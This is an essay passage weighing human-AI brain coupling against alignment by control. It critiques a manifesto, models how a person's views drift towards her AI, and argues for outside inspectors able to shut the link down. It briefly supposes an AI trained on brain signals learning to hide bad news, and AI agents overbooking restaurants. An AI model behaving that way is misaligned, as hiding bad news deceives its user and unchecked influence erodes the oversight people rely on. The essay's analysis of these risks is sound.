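Ana gains 2 by enhancing, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both enhance and end up with 8 each, although both would have preferred to stay at 10. If enhancement also made each of them 3 points more productive, they would each end up with 11, which is better than where they started. But Ana would still get only 6 if she alone refused. People who would rather not be enhanced therefore face just as much pressure when enhancement benefits society as when it is pure waste.

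Ana and Ben could escape by agreeing to refuse enhancement, much as athletes agree to drug testing. The agreement fails if their clients can turn to someone outside it, such as an enhanced competitor abroad or an AI agent, which needs no enhancement. States face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by political scientist Morgan MacInnes and others on how competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective. A country that limited enhancement or AI for its citizens' sake might therefore fall behind one that didn't.

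### Pugnet's case for coupling

Saturnin Pugnet thinks people can escape this decline only by joining their minds to AI. His manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) contrasts two ways to make AI do what people want. Alignment by control restrains the machine from outside, through rules, monitoring and the power to shut it down. Alignment by integration connects human values and intentions directly to the machine, through a brain-computer interface. Pugnet expects control to work for a few more years but believes "only integration will last", because people's ability to supervise AI does not grow with AI's abilities. He also thinks people will lose the chance to set the terms once AI becomes too powerful to steer.

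He is probably right that supervision is falling behind, since people review only a small fraction of agents' actions. He gives three reasons to prefer brain interfaces, and they are not equally convincing. First, the interfaces would provide a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, the human brain. But tyrants have human brains too, so copying the design would not guarantee good aims. Second, the interfaces would widen the connection between mind and machine, but this would help little if people can state their intentions at only about 10 bits a second.

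The third is to let AI learn values directly from the brain instead of guessing them from what people write and do. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* describes an early step, a system from the Korean institute KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia that reads brainwaves through the scalp while a person watches an AI act. One pattern appears when the AI pursues the wrong goal, for instance bringing coffee to someone who wanted water. Another appears when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way, for instance walking to the tap when a bottle was within reach. The AI could use the difference to work out what to correct.

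Learning from these signals would make an assistant less annoying, and it might help people who can't speak. But the signals are a less reliable guide to a person's values. They show that something differed from what the person expected or hoped for, which is also true of bad news from an honest doctor, so an AI that learned to avoid them might learn to hide bad news. People also disapprove of some of their own reactions. A smoker who wants to quit would not want an AI to treat her craving as her real preference.

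Coupling each AI to one person also does not address conflicts between people. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI systems that book restaurants in San Francisco. The systems make extra reservations to be sure of a table for their users, the restaurants' AI systems overbook in response, and on a Friday evening hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. This happens even though every AI serves its user faithfully. A brain interface would give each AI more exact information about what its user wanted, but preventing this outcome would require shared rules.

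### Influence in both directions

The most serious objection to integration is that a link that carries a person's values to a machine can also carry the machine's values back. This can begin even if the link only reads from the brain, because people adapt to whatever responds to them. *Una interfaz cerebro-ordenador permite controlar videojuegos con la mente* (Piacente, 2026) describes a Yale experiment by Erica Busch and colleagues in which volunteers in a brain scanner learned to move a video-game character by thought. They learned in under an hour only when the software followed their brain's natural patterns of activity. Their brain activity reorganised as they learned, and the amount of reorganisation predicted how well they did. *Your BCI can keep 99% of the variance and lose the command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports that researchers have also modelled how a decoder's help might shape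 what monkeys' brains learn. These changes concern movement, and nobody has shown that an interface alters anyone's values.

A machine that writes to the brain could influence a person more directly. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) expects reading from and writing to the brain to become one of AI's most important uses within a decade, mainly for patients whom other treatments have failed. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that experiments on agency in people joined to AI this way are not yet feasible, so researchers have to simulate the connection.

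A simple model shows why the direction of influence matters. Put a person's view on some question at 20 on a scale of 100 and her AI's at 80. Each day she moves a small fraction *a* of the gap towards the AI, and the AI moves a small fraction *b* towards her. They end up agreeing at

(20*b* + 80*a*)/(*a* + *b*).

If the AI moves nine times as fast as she does, they meet at 26, close to where she began. If they move equally fast, they meet at 50. If the company has fixed the AI's view, she ends up at 80. The two agree perfectly in every case, so their agreement doesn't show whether the coupling has succeeded. Pugnet's title has the same ambiguity. He explains that a phase-locked circuit in electronics anchors itself to a master reference, and the hopes in the manifesto depend on the person being that reference.

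Real people don't drift steadily towards whatever they talk to, and the eight-week experiment with the covert chatbot suggests that *a* can be very small. Defenders of integration can also rightly say that spouses and friends influence each other without destroying anyone's agency. But a friend influences only a few people, and no company can change her overnight.

The best reply is to design the link so that the person's side prevails. *Alignment as Neural Integration* compares the ideal link to the brain system that detects conflicts between what we are thinking and what we need. The link would keep a lasting record of the person's values and earlier positions, check the AI's output against them and raise an alarm when they conflicted. In the model, it would record that she started at 20. Piumsomboon's design would also guarantee her the right to endorse, contest or override what the system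 does.

Such a record would show drift she hadn't noticed, but not whether the drift was a mistake. She may have moved from 20 to 50 because the AI gave her good reasons, and an assistant that kept pulling her back to the opinions she held at 25 would serve her badly. She would have to judge the change herself, preferably with the link switched off long enough to think about it alone.

Someone also has to check that the record is accurate and that the off switch works. The AI can't be trusted to do this, since its influence is what the record is meant to show, and the company that runs it may profit from that influence. Outside inspectors would have to do the job, with the power to shut the link down. Competition makes them more necessary, because an AI that never waits for a human brain will be faster than one that does, so companies would be tempted to loosen the link. Integration would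 therefore last only as long as outsiders could enforce it, and Pugnet expects that kind of control to fail.
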